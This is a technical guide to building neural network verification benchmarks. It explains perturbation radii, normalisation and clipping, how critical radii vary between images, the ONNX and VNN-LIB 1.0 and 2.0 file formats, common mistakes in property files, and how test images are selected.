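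The network therefore receives values between −2.429 and −2.175. For a pixel that needs no clipping, the radius on this scale is 0.0314/0.2023 = 0.155. Subtracting the mean moves the interval without changing its width, so only the standard deviation affects the radius. Green and blue have slightly different standard deviations, which give radii of 0.157 and 0.156. A property written in normalised units therefore needs separate limits for each colour.

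Applying a radius on the wrong scale produces no error message. If an author applies 0.0314 directly to the normalised pixel, the true radius is 0.0314 × 0.2023 = 0.0063, or about 1.6 brightness levels instead of eight. On a network that takes pixels from 0 to 255, 0.0314 is about a thirtieth of one level, and almost every property holds trivially. In both cases the verifier's results look excellent. The opposite mistake is possible with the traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP, whose radii are 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.039 and 0.059 on the 0–1 scale. A radius of 1 on the 0–1 scale would include every possible image.

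Clipping matters most on MNIST, where most of the image is background pixels with a value of exactly 0. Clipping halves their range from [−ε, ε] to [0, ε]. A proof without clipping also covers the clipped ball, but a counterexample found without clipping may contain negative brightness, which makes it an invalid image. Even when the scale is right, a tool that searches on one scale and converts the result to another can produce a counterexample just outside the ball because of rounding. This mattered in VNN-COMP 2026 because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the organisers checked the inputs of counterexamples against the written limits without any tolerance.

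### Customary radii and their origin

Authors usually take a radius from earlier papers rather than derive one from an application, and a few values have become standard. All radii in the table are on the 0–1 scale.

| Dataset | Inputs | Customary radii |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 for robustly trained networks, about 0.01 to 0.05 for ordinary ones |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255, sometimes 1/255 for larger networks |
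| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 1/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 at the usual size | 4/255 for attacks and adversarial training, 1/255 for certified training on reduced images |

Mądry and colleagues' work on adversarial training made 0.3 the standard radius for MNIST and 8/255 the standard for CIFAR-10. They wrote the MNIST radius on the 0–1 scale but the CIFAR-10 radius as 8, on the 0–255 scale. The MNIST radius can be almost ten times as large because the digits are nearly black and white. A network can undo most of the perturbation by treating everything below 0.5 as black, which does not work for photographs.

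The smaller pair comes from certified training. Wong and Kolter used 0.1 on MNIST and proved that no perturbation within that radius could raise their network's test error above 5.8%. In a 2018 follow-up paper, they and two co-authors reported CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 and 8/255. Later researchers kept these values to compare their results with earlier ones.

Benchmarks generally use smaller radii for larger images. In an l∞ ball, every pixel can change by up to ε at once, so a weighted sum over more pixels can change by a larger amount.

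Work beyond verification benchmarks also copies radii. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which verifies small circuits extracted from networks, takes its radii from ranges common in earlier verification work or tunes them by experiment. It notes that a ball that is too small makes the result trivial, while one that is too large contains unrealistic inputs. *VNN* (2023) sets the range separately for each dataset, according to how robust the networks are. Its largest radii are 0.1 for MNIST, 0.01 for CHB-MIT (brain recordings) and 0.2 for MIT-BIH (heart recordings). Conventions based on visible changes in brightness don't apply to these recordings.

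### Training at one radius and testing at another

The training radius controls how robust the network becomes and how easy it is to verify, while the test radius controls how hard the instance is. The α,β-CROWN team adversarially trained two residual networks for VNN-COMP 2021, ResNet-2B and the larger ResNet-4B, at a radius of 2/255. Before choosing the test radii, they measured how many images PGD and plain CROWN could decide. The last column is the difference, which is the share of images that neither method decides.

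| Network | Test radius | Withstood PGD | Proved by CROWN | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 1/255 | 62.24% | 57.16% | 5.08% |
| ResNet-2B | 2/255 | 54.82% | 26.88% | 27.94% |
| ResNet-4B | 1/255 | 69.75% | 23.28% | 46.47% |
| ResNet-4B | 2/255 | 61.41% | 0.24% | 61.17% |

The benchmark tests ResNet-2B at a radius of 2/255 and ResNet-4B at 1/255. Bak and colleagues say these radii were chosen to give an appropriate level of difficulty. At 1/255, a single pass of CROWN would have verified most of the robust images for ResNet-2B. At 2/255, CROWN could verify almost nothing on ResNet-4B, and tools can't be compared on a benchmark that none of them can solve.

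Authors can also train at a larger radius than they intend to test. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) ran one verifier at several radii on networks trained at several radii. Verification was slower at larger test radii and, at a given test radius, faster on networks trained at larger radii. At the smallest test radius, training at a larger radius raised the share of images proved robust but lowered the share that withstood PGD, so it had made proofs easier without making the network more robust at that test radius.

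For adversarially trained networks, the share of properties proved usually falls quickly as the test radius grows. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports this decline and presents a training method that aims to keep neurons stable and largely avoids the decline. A benchmark result should therefore state both the training radius and the test radius.

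### Why difficulty peaks near the critical radius

The critical radius of an input, often written ε*, is the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If a property holds at some radius, it also holds at every smaller one, so each image has a single radius at which the answer changes from unsat to sat.

The distance depends on the norm. In the two-ReLU example, the l∞ critical radius is 0.15, and one of the nearest points at which the answer changes is (0.65, 0.35). The Euclidean distance to that point is 0.212. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) use Euclidean distance in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*. For each wrong class, they solve a system of polynomial equations to find the nearest point where its output equals the correct class's output, then take the smallest of these distances. They can ignore the other classes in each calculation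 because if a third class had a higher output at that point, it would have tied with the correct class closer to the input.

Troxell and colleagues compute the l∞ version for ReLU networks with mixed-integer programming, again one wrong class at a time. Any radius below the result gives a robust instance, though with only a small margin if the radius is close to the result. Exact computation is feasible only for small networks. For larger ones, one has to bracket the critical radius between the largest radius at which a verifier can prove robustness and the smallest at which it finds a counterexample.

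The example shows why instances near the critical radius are hard. At radius ε, interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least 0.3 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε. Intervals therefore prove robustness only below 0.075, half the critical radius. Above 0.15, counterexamples fill two corners of the square. Their share of its area is ((2ε − 0.3)/(2ε))², which is close to zero just above 0.15.

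| ε | Interval bound on the margin | True minimum margin | Share of the square that is misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.06 | none |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.02 | 1 in 256 |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.30 | 1 in 4 |

At a radius of 0.05, the method that needs the least compute settles the instance. At 0.12, a verifier needs splitting or better bounds. At 0.16, it needs a directed search to find a counterexample, while at 0.30 a few random guesses will probably find one. With hundreds of pixels instead of two inputs, the misclassified share of the perturbation region is usually far smaller at radii just above the critical one, and even PGD may miss it.

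The start of the hard range depends on the verifier. CROWN's linear bounds are exact in this example and prove every radius below 0.15, so ε = 0.12 is hard for interval bounds but easy for CROWN. On larger networks every method has a hard range, because a larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats both the radius and the network's size as sources of difficulty.

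Experiments on real networks show the same peak. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) scanned radii from 0.001 to 0.4, first in steps of 0.02 and then in steps of 0.002 from both sides of the transition from unsat to sat. Each query had a one-hour limit, and many near the transition still timed out.

### One radius for all images or one for each

Results at a fixed radius are easy to interpret. If a verifier proves robustness at 2/255 for 60% of a random sample of test images, then 60% is an estimate of the network's verified accuracy, and other researchers can compare it with theirs. However, critical radii vary from image to image, so at any fixed radius some images are trivially robust and others trivially vulnerable. The OVAL team, which develops a branch-and-bound verifier at Oxford, criticized most benchmarks of the time for this and chose a separate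 radius for every image.

The method goes back to Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. They took CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, picked one wrong class at random for each, and asked whether a perturbation could make that class win. They then searched for a difficult radius with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that splits ReLUs:

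1. Start at the radius used to train the network.
2. Run BaBSR. If it proves the property, try a larger radius; if it finds a counterexample, try a smaller one.
3. Halve the remaining range each time, and keep only radii at which BaBSR proves the property or runs out of time.

With a limit of 3,600 seconds, this gave Lu and Kumar 1,666 test properties on their base network. They classed 467 as easy because BaBSR took less than 800 seconds, 773 as medium because it took up to 2,400 seconds, and the remaining 426 as hard. They used the set to test a graph neural network that chooses which ReLU to split. The network reduced the number of branches and the average time by at least half in each group.

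BaBSR, one of the methods under comparison, thus defined the difficulty levels. It could not time out on an easy or medium property, because a timeout would have put the property in another group, and Lu and Kumar say that its timeout rates there are not comparable with the other methods' rates. They consider the remaining figures fair, which is a little generous for the hard group. BaBSR may need 2,400 seconds because the property is difficult or because it made a few unlucky splits early on, and any competitor that splits differently will look faster in the second case. Selection favors BaBSR in the easy group, but the new method also won there, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The set also leaves out known counterexamples, so it hardly tests a verifier's ability to find them.

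The OVAL benchmark for VNN-COMP 2021 avoids running a complete verifier during selection. For each image, the team ran two binary searches between 0 and 16/255. One finds the largest radius at which a standard attack fails, and the other finds the smallest radius at which inexpensive linear bounds fail to prove robustness. With ε_lb as the smaller result and ε_ub as the larger, the radius is

ε = ⅓ ε_lb + ⅔ ε_ub.

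If intervals replaced the linear bounds in the two-ReLU example, the results would be 0.075 and 0.15, and the formula would give ε = 0.125. The property is true at that radius, so no attack can succeed, but intervals cannot prove it. On a real network, the attack may fail at radii well above the critical radius, so the chosen instance can be either sat or unsat. The published description gives a tolerance of 0.1 for both searches. This presumably means a tenth of one brightness level, because 0.1 on the 0–1 scale would be larger than the whole search range, which ends at 0.063.

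This selection is still biased, but the bias depends on one attack and one bounding method. The selection removes the instances that either of them settles, so a tool whose first stage relies on the same bounds loses its easiest points, while a tool with tighter initial bounds keeps some of its easy points.

Researchers still choose radii using their own baseline verifier. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) introduces Oliva, which changes the order in which branch and bound explores its cases. The paper's radius search also covers 0 to 16/255, starting in the middle, and accepts the first radius at which a baseline verifier has to split the problem. The search gave 690 instances on five networks. The table shows how many instances each tool solved within 1,000 seconds on two of these networks, using the better of Oliva's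 two variants for each network.

| Network | Instances | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL base network (CIFAR-10) | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 159 |
| Four layers of 256 (MNIST) | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 |

Oliva uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs as the baseline, so comparing them isolates the effect of the order of exploration. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is harder to interpret. The selection removed instances that the baseline's bounds settle immediately, which should if anything have helped the tools that use other bounds. But α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors, and the machine described in the paper has eight processor cores and no graphics processor. The radius search also runs no separate attack, so it can accept a radius far above the critical one. Much of Oliva's advantage came from finding counterexamples sooner,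 and on properties that turned out to be true it was about as fast as the baseline.

Per-image radii make the instances more informative, but the share of instances solved no longer corresponds to verified accuracy. It describes only the verifier and should not be read as the robustness of the network. Anyone building such a set should publish each radius and the tool that selected it. Selecting the radii with an attack and a bounding method that do not come from the tools under test would reduce the bias further.

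### How critical radii vary between images

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how much the critical radius varies between images. They took 12 ordinary, fully connected MNIST networks from the verification literature and tested each on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. Removing misclassified images left 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and recorded the largest radius at which a complete verifier could prove the network robust, with a one-hour limit per query.

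A plain binary search wastes time when a query near the critical radius runs for an hour without an answer. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran queries at two radii at once. A proof at the larger radius makes the query at the smaller one unnecessary, and a counterexample at the smaller radius does the same for the larger. On the training images this cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but raised the total processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. In 61 of the 2,301 cases, a failed query left a gap between the largest proved radius and the smallest falsified one.

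Mean critical radii on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across networks. An ordinary MNIST network is therefore vulnerable on most images at ε = 0.1 and on nearly all at 0.3, so those radii make sense only for networks trained to be robust. Four of the networks match VNN-COMP 2021 networks in name or size, so their critical radii can be compared with the perturbation radii used there.

| Network | Mean critical radius | Smallest critical radius | Radii in VNN-COMP 2021 |
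|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.03 and 0.05 |
| 4 layers of 256 | 0.067 | 0.011 | 0.03 and 0.05 |
| 6 layers of 256 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.03 and 0.05 |
| 8 hidden layers of 200 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

A radius of 0.05 is well above the mean critical radius for the shallowest network, so most of its instances at that radius should be sat. For the deepest network, 0.015 is less than a quarter of the mean, so most instances should be unsat. The ERAN team, which proposed that instance set, presumably expected the network's depth to make the bounds loose even at radii far below the critical radius.

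The choice of radius can reverse a comparison between two networks. At a radius of 0.012, one network in the study was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution of critical radii, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, most images have fairly small critical radii and a few have much larger ones. With about 100 images per network, the test could easily miss moderate departures, so the log-normal shape is only a convenient approximation. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images. For five networks, they also found none between the original 100 training images and 400 others, so a modest sample is enough to estimate what share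 of images will be sat at a given radius.

A benchmark author can't reuse one network's radii for another, because the critical radii of the same test images on two networks had an average rank correlation of only 0.39, and for one pair it was 0.13. Critical radii also differed significantly between digits for most of the MNIST networks that Bosman, Münz and colleagues examined. At a fixed radius, a sample with too many images of one digit can therefore make a benchmark easier or harder.

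The method works less well on the networks that matter most for current benchmarks. Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurement with α,β-CROWN on robustly trained and convolutional networks. On one convolutional MNIST network trained with PGD at 0.3, every test image had at least one failed query between the proved and the falsified radius, and the average gap was 0.036. For a small convolutional network, the gap was 0.037 after PGD training but 0.006 after DiffAI, which trains on guaranteed bounds. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, the verifier could answer no queries for 62% of the images. Adversarial training raised the critical radii in most cases, but the precise increase for such networks is still unknown.

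### Do such small balls represent a real threat?

Mangal (2019) argues in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that the usual definitions of robustness are too strong, because practical networks are unlikely to satisfy them and real inputs do not come from an adversary. Mangal proposes requiring instead that a network be robust with at least a given probability over the inputs it is likely to receive. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.16, uniform random noise causes an error once in 256 tries. Some applications could tolerate that rate, but the instance counts as falsified, just like one where every perturbation causes an error.

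*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) accepts small neighbourhoods around known data as a "fair testbed" for robustness but argues that they are too restrictive to verify unseen inputs. A new photograph almost never lies within eight brightness levels of a test image at every pixel, so a proof about the test image does not apply to it. The paper instead defines regions according to which neurons are active, and such a region can contain inputs far from any known image.

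Enlarging the ball does not solve this problem. At ε = 0.5, every image's ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier can be robust on images of two different classes. Even well below that radius, a perturbation can erase or redraw parts of an object, so a changed answer may be correct. The l∞ norm is also a poor measure of ordinary changes. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a larger change than any customary radius allows. In the two-ReLU example, brightening both inputs equally never changes the answer, although the ball of radius 0.2 contains counterexamples.

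Someone who needs assurance about a particular system should therefore start from the changes it will encounter. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), by researchers at the Hebrew University and Airbus, does this for an image classifier under development at Airbus. It verifies robustness to noise and to changes in brightness and contrast. Brightness and contrast changes alter all the pixels together rather than independently.

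Small l∞ balls are usually defended as a way to test verifiers, and they serve that purpose well. A benchmark's author can adjust the radius until the instance is as hard as required, and the bounding and splitting used to prove robustness on a ball also work on other input sets, including those in the ACAS Xu properties. Results on these balls do not support claims about deployed systems. For example, a verified accuracy of 60% at 2/255 does not measure how the network handles rain, glare or a dirty lens.

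## Writing the network and the property as files

A benchmark has to store its networks and properties in a form that every verifier reads the same way. Since 2021, VNN-COMP has used ONNX files for networks and VNN-LIB files for properties. The file `instances.csv` lists the network-property pairs and the timeout for each. The VNN-COMP organisers also ask anyone proposing a benchmark for a script that generates new instances from a random seed.

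Each row of the list is one instance, with the timeout in seconds at the end:

```
onnx/two_relu.onnx,vnnlib/two_relu_0.1.vnnlib,1
```

Verifiers such as the one documented in NeVer2's *Command-line interface* accept either a single pair of files or the whole list of pairs. Keeping the pairs in a separate list avoids duplicating the files. ACAS Xu has 45 networks and 10 properties, four of which apply to every network and six to one network each, so its list has 186 rows.

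### The network file

ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is an open format that stores a network as a graph of operators together with their weights. PyTorch and other training frameworks can export to it. The two-ReLU example needs three operators:

1. `Gemm`, which computes weighted sums and adds constants, gives h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x2 − x1.
2. `Relu` replaces negative values with zero.
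3. A second `Gemm` gives y0 = 0·h1 + 0·h2 + 0.3 and y1 = h1 + h2.

ONNX has many more operators than verifiers can handle. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) limits VNN-LIB to 21 of them, which is enough for most sequential networks in VNN-COMP at the time.

Benchmark authors sometimes rebuild a network to suit the verifiers. The TLLVerifyBench networks have several parallel computation paths, but many verifiers accept only a single chain of layers, so the benchmark's author combined the paths into one fully connected network whose weight matrices are mostly zeros. The NN4Sys team started with a database index made of several small networks and a switch that selects one of them. Verifiers could not handle the switch, so the team replaced the index with a single larger network. A proof about such a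 replacement does not automatically apply to the original system.

### The property file

This is the complete VNN-LIB 1.0 file for the two-ReLU example at radius 0.1:

```
; input (0.5, 0.5), radius 0.1, correct class 0
; x1 and x2
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
; y0 and y1
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
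(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

The semicolon starts a comment. Each `declare-const` line introduces one real-valued variable. Numbering starts at zero, so x1 becomes `X_0` and x2 becomes `X_1`. X stands for inputs and Y for outputs, and only these letters connect the variables to the network.

Each `assert` line adds a condition, with the comparison sign in front, so `(>= X_0 0.4)` means X_0 ≥ 0.4. The first four conditions describe the square around (0.5, 0.5). The last describes a wrong answer, in which class 1 scores at least as high as class 0.

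All five conditions must hold at once, where the network computes Y_0 and Y_1 from X_0 and X_1. The file therefore describes a counterexample, so unsat means the network is robust on the square.

The author thus has to write the opposite of the desired property, which is easy to forget. Even published explanations differ on this. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output conditions as the safe zone, and in their cruise-control example they require the acceleration to stay between −3 and 1. If an author copied that range into a VNN-COMP file, a controller that always returns 0 would count as falsified, although it never leaves the range. The competition needs the opposite condition:

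```
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

*TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post about a tool that converts property files to a binary format, also explains `(>= Y_0 Y_1)` as a condition the network must satisfy, but under VNN-COMP's rules that line describes a failure.

### All wrong classes or a single target

For a digit classifier and an image of a seven, robustness means that output 7 is larger than each of the other nine. The opposite is that at least one of the nine is as large as output 7 or larger. The property therefore becomes a disjunction:

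```
(assert (or
  (>= Y_0 Y_7) (>= Y_1 Y_7) (>= Y_2 Y_7)
  (>= Y_3 Y_7) (>= Y_4 Y_7) (>= Y_5 Y_7)
  (>= Y_6 Y_7) (>= Y_8 Y_7) (>= Y_9 Y_7)))
```

Writing the nine comparisons as separate `assert` lines would be a serious mistake, because a counterexample would then need all nine wrong classes to score at least as high as the seven at once. Suppose a three-class network outputs 5, 6 and 1 for an input whose correct class is 0. The network has misclassified the input because 6 exceeds 5. These outputs satisfy the disjunction but not two separate assertions, because 1 is less than 5. A benchmark with this mistake makes networks look far more robust than they are.

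A single-target property tests one wrong class only:

```
(assert (>= Y_3 Y_7))
```

Unsat here means that no input in the ball gives the three a higher score than the seven, although a one or a nine might still score higher. The network is robust on the ball only if all nine single-target properties are unsat, so at any given radius a single-target property is at least as likely to hold as the full one.

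The share of single-target properties a verifier proves can differ widely from the share of images it proves robust against every class. Suppose it proves 95% of the single-target properties, with nine targets per image. Each image then has 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 unproved targets on average. The share of images proved robust against every class could be anywhere from 55%, if no image has more than one unproved target, to 95%, if every image with an unproved target has all nine unproved.

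Running times are not comparable either. A verifier has to rule out nine classes to prove the full property but only one to prove the single-target version. To falsify the full property, it can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Lu and Kumar's CIFAR-10 properties use one random target per image, so their solved percentages are not comparable with those on all-class benchmarks such as Challenging Certified Training.

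The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, because one comparison is enough. This is the case for the safeNLP benchmark, which accounts for 1,054 of the 3,008 property files in VNN-COMP 2026.

### The limits of VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language of satisfiability solvers, but had no formal grammar. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers so ended up implementing incompatible variants. Variable names differ, for example. The paper's 1.0 example uses `X0` rather than `X_0`, and Demarchi and colleagues require the names to match those in the ONNX file.

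Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input and one output. This excludes monotonicity, the property that a larger input never gives a smaller output, because a counterexample consists of two inputs to the same network. The usual workaround was to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. The verification platform CAISAR (2024) added a feature that builds these files automatically. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that will run in practice, and that a solver can no longer share bounds between the copies.

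Parts of the property had to go into the network for other reasons too. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the permitted output range depends on the input, so the network has an added connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison. The ml4acopf benchmark checks predictions for a power grid. Measuring how far a prediction violates physical constraints requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB doesn't have, so the network file contains these calculations as well.

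Finally, version 1.0 offered only one numeric type, `Real`, whose variables are exact. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every operation, and an author could not specify whether a proof should cover exact or floating-point arithmetic.

### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, together with parsers for several programming languages. After a line with the version number, the two-ReLU example becomes:

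```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.6))
(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

The declaration gives the type and shape of each input and output. The leading 1 is the batch size, the number of inputs that the network processes together. The names f, X and Y don't have to match those in the ONNX file, so re-exporting the network under new names doesn't invalidate the property. For a CIFAR-10 image, one `declare-input` line replaces 3,072 declarations, although the file still needs 6,144 bounds.

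The type `real` lets a verifier treat the network as an exact function, but the proof may then fail under rounding. With `float32`, the proof has to cover the 32-bit arithmetic that the network really uses. Roy and colleagues note that many existing solvers handle only real numbers, so many tools do not meet this requirement.

A file can now declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks two declarations as the same network, which lets an author specify monotonicity. The keyword `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. An author can also declare several inputs or constrain values in a hidden layer.

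Accounts differ on whether the arithmetic is new. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the additions, but Roy and colleagues write that the arithmetic operators are the same as in 1.0. The missing grammar probably explains the disagreement. SMT-LIB has multiplication, but whether a 1.0 file could multiply two variables depended on each tool's parser. The 2.0 grammar explicitly allows it. An author can therefore describe a Euclidean ball, which the box limits of ordinary 1.0 files cannot. For the example, with radius 0.1:

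```
(assert (<= (+ (* (- X[0,0] 0.5) (- X[0,0] 0.5))
               (* (- X[0,1] 0.5) (- X[0,1] 0.5))) 0.01))
```

Addition, subtraction and multiplication are the only arithmetic operations in the grammar, so ml4acopf's sines would still have to stay in the network.

The new standard also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each file means. A query is satisfiable if some input makes every assertion true, so the assertions describe a counterexample. ONNX has no formal semantics, so Roy and colleagues list what VNN-LIB needs from a network format, such as its numeric types and the function each network computes, and define the language in those terms. As a result, a new ONNX release doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB. They also formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its definitions are consistent.

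Benchmark authors adopted 2.0 within months. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 regular-track benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 came in both 1.0 and 2.0 versions, and that four extended-track benchmarks came in 2.0 only. Judging by their names, these four test monotonicity, pairs of similar networks, nonlinear constraints and several kinds of input. They contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances.

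The tools adopted 2.0 less completely. They handled most of the 2.0 files and used the 1.0 version when a file contained a construct they did not support, except for SobolBox, which reads only 1.0. The organisers want to move fully to 2.0 in 2027. Until then, an author who wants results from every tool should publish both versions and check that they describe the same property.

Converting a file from VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0 can require changing its expressions as well as its variable names. In 2.0, `and` and `or` need at least two arguments, while 1.0 files often wrap a single comparison in `and`. The VNN-LIB project's Python package finds such errors, but its version numbers don't match the format's: package version 1.0 reads VNN-LIB 2.0, and package version 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0.

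### Common mistakes and how to find them

A file can have correct syntax and still describe the wrong problem. The most useful test is to generate every property once with radius zero. The lower and upper limits then coincide, so they give the exact input that the network will receive. Running these inputs through ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, should reproduce the original network's outputs apart from small rounding differences. Verifiers should return unsat for every correctly classified image.

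Clipping shifts the midpoint of the limits in the final file, so they cannot replace this test. A black pixel with ε = 0.1 has limits of 0 and 0.1, so the midpoint is 0.05 instead of 0.

| Mistake | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Property not negated | Almost every instance is sat within seconds | The unperturbed image must not satisfy the output assertion |
| Separate assertions instead of `or` | Implausibly many instances are unsat | A correctly classified image of any other class must satisfy the output assertion |
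| Normalisation applied twice or not at all | The ONNX file has low accuracy, and many instances are sat immediately | Run unperturbed test images through the ONNX file and compare its accuracy with the original network's |
| Wrong axis order | Low accuracy again, though some images survive | Compare all outputs with the original network's, on at least a hundred images |
| Missing clipping | Counterexamples contain impossible pixel values | Compare the lowest and highest limits in the file with the valid pixel range |
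| Unclear rule for ties | A counterexample has two equal top outputs, and tools may disagree about it | Look for `>` where the definition requires `>=`, or the reverse |
| Rounded bounds | The radius in the file differs from the published one | Compare half the distance between the limits of an unclipped pixel with ε |
| Unsupported operator | One tool solves nothing in the whole benchmark | Run each tool on one very easy instance |

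Normalisation causes errors because it can go in either file. Some authors make it the first layer of the ONNX file and write the property in ordinary pixel values, while others apply it to the limits in the property. Doing both normalises the image twice. Cropping causes similar errors. The TinyImageNet benchmark describes its images as 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, but lists an effective input size of 9,408. This matches a 56 × 56 crop, which anyone regenerating the properties must also apply.

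Axis order matters because a 1.0 file often stores an image as a single numbered list. Demarchi and colleagues call for row-major order, in which the last index changes fastest, but their formula multiplies each index by the sizes of the dimensions before it, so the first index changes fastest instead. For channel 1, row 2, column 3 of a CIFAR-10 image with shape 3 × 32 × 32, counting from zero, row-major order gives 1 × 1,024 + 2 × 32 + 3 = 1,091, but the printed formula gives 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 96 = 295. ONNX flattens arrays in row-major order, so authors should use 1,091.

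Verifiers can introduce the same error when they load the network. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* tells users to state the order of the dimensions during import. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB replaces the single list position with one index per dimension and requires the declared shape to match the network's. The shape requirement catches a file that puts the colour channel last instead of first, but not one that swaps the rows and columns of a square image. Testing with a single image may also miss the swap, since a handwritten zero or eight looks much the same with its rows and columns swapped.

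The direction of a comparison also depends on the network. The ACAS Xu networks choose the advisory with the smallest output, so a robustness property for them needs `<=` where an image classifier needs `>=`. The first check in the table also catches a reversed comparison.

Writing `>=` in the file counts a tie as a counterexample, which matches the stricter definition of robustness, while `>` matches the looser one. Ties may be more frequent in fully binarised networks, whose outputs can be whole numbers. Authors should test strict comparisons on several tools, since the parser in Agate, a new verifier in 2026, did not support them.

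Rounding the radius can make the ball smaller or larger than the published one. The radius 8/255 is 0.031372…. Rounding it to 0.03 reduces it to 7.65 brightness levels, so a proof doesn't cover the whole published ball. Rounding it to 0.0314 increases it to 8.007 levels, so a counterexample may lie outside the published ball. Nine significant digits are enough to identify any 32-bit floating-point number exactly.

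Even a short decimal such as 0.6 may have no exact 32-bit form; the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.60000002. A tool that places a counterexample on the upper edge of the ball may therefore return an input just outside it, which the 2026 organisers would reject. An author can prevent this by rounding each limit inwards to a 32-bit number before writing the file.

VNN-COMP gives zero points for a crash, a timeout or an "unknown", so an unsupported operator is easy to mistake for a difficult instance. The VNN-LIB Solver Database lists the self-reported capabilities of registered verifiers, and authors can search it by operator. Removing the operator is often the simplest solution. For example, a final softmax layer preserves the order of the outputs, so an image classifier predicts the same classes without it.

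## Selecting the images and controlling difficulty

Benchmark authors must choose which test images to include. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the network's verified accuracy, but many of its instances are too easy to distinguish a good verifier from a simple one. Authors therefore discard easy instances, and each filter changes the proportions of sat and unsat instances.

### Drawing the images

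The simplest way to select images is to take the first ones in the test set. The Cifar2020 benchmark uses the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, excluding those the network misclassifies. Anyone can reproduce this selection, but a team can also tune its verifier to those exact images.

Drawing the images with a random seed avoids the problem. A seed is a number that determines a random generator's output, so organisers can pick it late and others can still reproduce the draw. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain that participants fixed their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. Participants could therefore tune for the networks and the type of property, but not for individual images.

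Seeds can control more than the choice of images. The VGGNet16 benchmark also uses a seed to choose which pixels may change. *NeuroCodeBench*, which generates the SAT ReLU benchmark, takes a seed as a command-line argument and uses it to build new networks as well as new properties.

Small samples give noisy results. If half of all eligible images are robust, the robust share of a random sample has a standard error of 13 percentage points with 15 images, 5 points with 100, and 3.5 points with 200. Testing the same image at several radii adds less information than testing new images. For example, the traffic-sign benchmark has 45 instances but only three images per network, each at five radii.

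### What each filter removes

After drawing an image, an author can apply three tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run the network on the unperturbed image and discard the image if the answer is wrong.
2. Run an attack such as PGD and discard the image if it finds a counterexample.
3. Run a fast bounding method such as CROWN and discard the image if it proves robustness.

The order affects the computing time but not which images survive, since each test looks at one image at a time.

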